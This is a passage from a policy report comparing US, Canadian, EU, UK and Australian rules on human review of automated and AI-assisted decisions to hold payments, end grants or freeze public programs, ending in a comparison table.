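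In August, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, also addressed what counts as a "principal basis" in its guidance on hiring. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, wrote that AI output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the evidence and justifies the decision from it, but that it is one if officials simply approve what the AI proposes. Kupor, the agency's director, consulted OMB on the guidance, but it isn't an official OMB ruling and doesn't cover grants.

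By that standard, the humanities terminations would clearly not count as independent decisions, because Fox copied ChatGPT's rationales. A grants officer who read the roofer's invoice and contract, then recorded a reason for the hold, would probably have made an independent decision, but an officer who approved 500 holds in a day would not have.

The distinction is sensible, but it gives agencies a reason to overstate how carefully their officials review AI output. It also exempts tools from OMB's testing and monitoring requirements when human review is good, even though officials who see only flagged payments can't find the ones the software missed. A critic quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) said agencies often treat a tool as not high-impact if it doesn't make the decision itself.

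### Canada's four levels

Canada's rules come closest to varying how much authority humans have depending on the decision. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels by their likely effects.

| Level | Likely effects | Human role | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
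| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Canadian government departments must publish an impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system. They must also tell people how to challenge the system's decisions. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can take any measure that Canada's financial administration law allows.

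The directive is broader than OMB's memo. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive protects businesses as well as individuals and covers tools that estimate the probability of fraud, even if an officer makes the final decision. It also covers pilots that affect real clients. Rule-based systems can fall under it too, unless they only perform calculations or apply clear legal criteria.

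Under these levels, software could probably hold $12,000 of a clinic's monthly draw on its own, but a person would have to decide whether to end a research grant that would be hard to restart. A department assigns a level to each system rather than each decision, so a system that usually places two-day holds might get a low level even if it occasionally stops enough money to close a small charity.

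The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* bases the impact level on a total score that covers reversibility and the economic interests of individuals, organizations and communities, among other factors. A low score on some questions could therefore offset a serious risk on another.

### European limits on decisions made only by machines

European law has restricted automated decisions since before modern AI. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) expanded protections from an earlier EU directive. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A software decision to end someone's housing benefit would meet that test, but a one-hour delay might not.

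The article has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. The third exception matters most for public money, because it lets a parliament allow software to decide benefit claims as long as the law protects people's rights and interests. Under the other two exceptions, people can ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the outcome.

A decision can still count as automated even if a person formally approves it. In 2023 the EU's top court ruled that a German company's credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. An agency that almost always followed a fraud score could face the same argument. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority advised that human assessors should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection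 Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

People can seek compensation for GDPR violations, and regulators can order an organization to stop processing data. Each country decides whether regulators can also fine public bodies. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for its handling of data on nationality in the childcare benefits system, long after parents had lost their money.

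The EU's AI Act adds requirements for the systems themselves. It classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. These systems must have trained overseers who can understand, override and stop them. The Act doesn't generally require the overseers to approve each decision before it takes effect, so Article 22 is still the stronger rule against a system that acts alone.

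The EU has postponed the duties for this kind of high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues note that AI agents aren't automatically high-risk. An agent that reviews payments to construction companies would not count as high-risk merely because it handles public money, since the listed category concerns benefits for people.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's limits after leaving the EU but loosened them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act largely removes the general ban on making significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to Freshfields. Strict limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

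Software could now more easily stop a benefit because of a mismatch in someone's wages than because of their medical records. In either case, the agency must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get human intervention. For most payments, this means an official gets involved after the decision instead of before it. The recipient has to notice the problem and complain, which is harder for someone without a phone or a fixed address.

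Wiggin's *Automated decision making* reports that the UK's data protection regulator has drafted guidance that would interpret "decision" broadly enough to include a conclusion that influences later action. The rules on automated decisions still apply only if the decision has significant effects and no person was meaningfully involved. If an organization breaks the rules, people can complain to the regulator or go to court.

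Australia's royal commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated public services. The framework would give people a clear way to challenge decisions and plain-language explanations of how the systems work, and would require agencies to open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. The commission also wanted a public body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, and later consulted on a framework.

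From December 10, 2026, a narrower change will require government agencies and companies to say in their privacy policies if they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect individuals. The privacy regulator will enforce the rule. This disclosure would have helped Robodebt's victims learn that a computer was involved, but it wouldn't have required an official to check the debts or made the averaging lawful.

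### Organizations, contracts and whole programs

An organization that loses public money usually can't rely on the rights that protect someone on welfare. In *Lujan v. G & G Fire Sprinklers* (2001), California had withheld, without a hearing, money owed for work by a subcontractor it accused of breaking wage laws. The US Supreme Court held that the chance to sue for breach of contract was enough. By similar reasoning, if software froze a $9,000 payment to a roofer, the roofer might have to go to court to get it, even if the software had clearly misread the contract.

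General US funding rules let agencies withhold payments from grantees that break the terms of their grants, but agencies must give those grantees a chance to object. The rules don't require a person to examine an AI system's finding before an agency withholds payment.

The people who depend on an organization may have even fewer rights. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials planned to end a nursing home's Medicare and Medicaid payments because it didn't meet the required standards. The Supreme Court ruled that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing, even though they might have to move, because the decision affected them only indirectly. The patients of a treatment center that lost its grant would probably have no such right either.

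A program freeze is harder still to challenge under these rules. Due process usually doesn't entitle people to individual hearings on a general policy, and American states can't claim it against the federal government because they aren't "persons" under the Constitution. Canada's guide exempts systems that support policy decisions from the directive and only suggests that departments follow it voluntarily. European data protection law protects individuals, so a state or a clinic has no rights under it.

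OMB's memo has the widest reach because it could apply when an AI recommendation to freeze a program is a principal basis for cutting off many organizations' funds. The memo would then require testing and oversight, but it would not require a senior official to make the decision or give the states a hearing. Spending laws, such as the Impoundment Control Act and the notice and hearing requirements for child-care money, protect more strongly against a freeze and apply whether or not AI is involved.

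None of these rules clearly covers many small payment holds that together stop a program. Each hold might be too brief to count as a significant decision in Europe and minor enough for software to impose alone in Canada. An agency could follow the rules for each payment without ever having to add up the holds.

The table shows how each rule would apply if AI made the decision or strongly influenced it.

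| Rule | Payment hold | Termination of a grant or contract | Program freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| US due process | May require a hearing before welfare stops, and often allows a later one for other benefits | Often leaves organizations to sue for breach of contract | Usually no individual hearing |
| Computer Matching Act | Requires verification before a match stops an individual's benefit | Generally doesn't apply to organizations | Doesn't cover a policy decision |
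| OMB memo M-25-21 | If high-impact, requires testing and oversight, with appeals for individuals | The same, but no promised appeal for organizations | Could require testing and oversight, but no hearing |
| Canada's directive | Software may decide alone at levels I and II | A person must decide at levels III and IV, including for businesses | Excludes systems that support policy decisions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts fully automated holds that significantly affect individuals | Protects individual grantees, not organizations | Gives organizations and governments no rights |
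| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Requires human oversight of AI that decides on essential benefits for individuals | Doesn't list grants to organizations or contracts as high-risk | Doesn't list freezes as high-risk |
| UK rules | Generally allow automation, with human review on request for significant decisions | Protect individual grantees, not organizations | Give organizations and governments no rights |
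| Australia's privacy law, from December 10, 2026 | Requires disclosure when programs use personal information for significant decisions | The same, for decisions about individuals | Requires no human approval |
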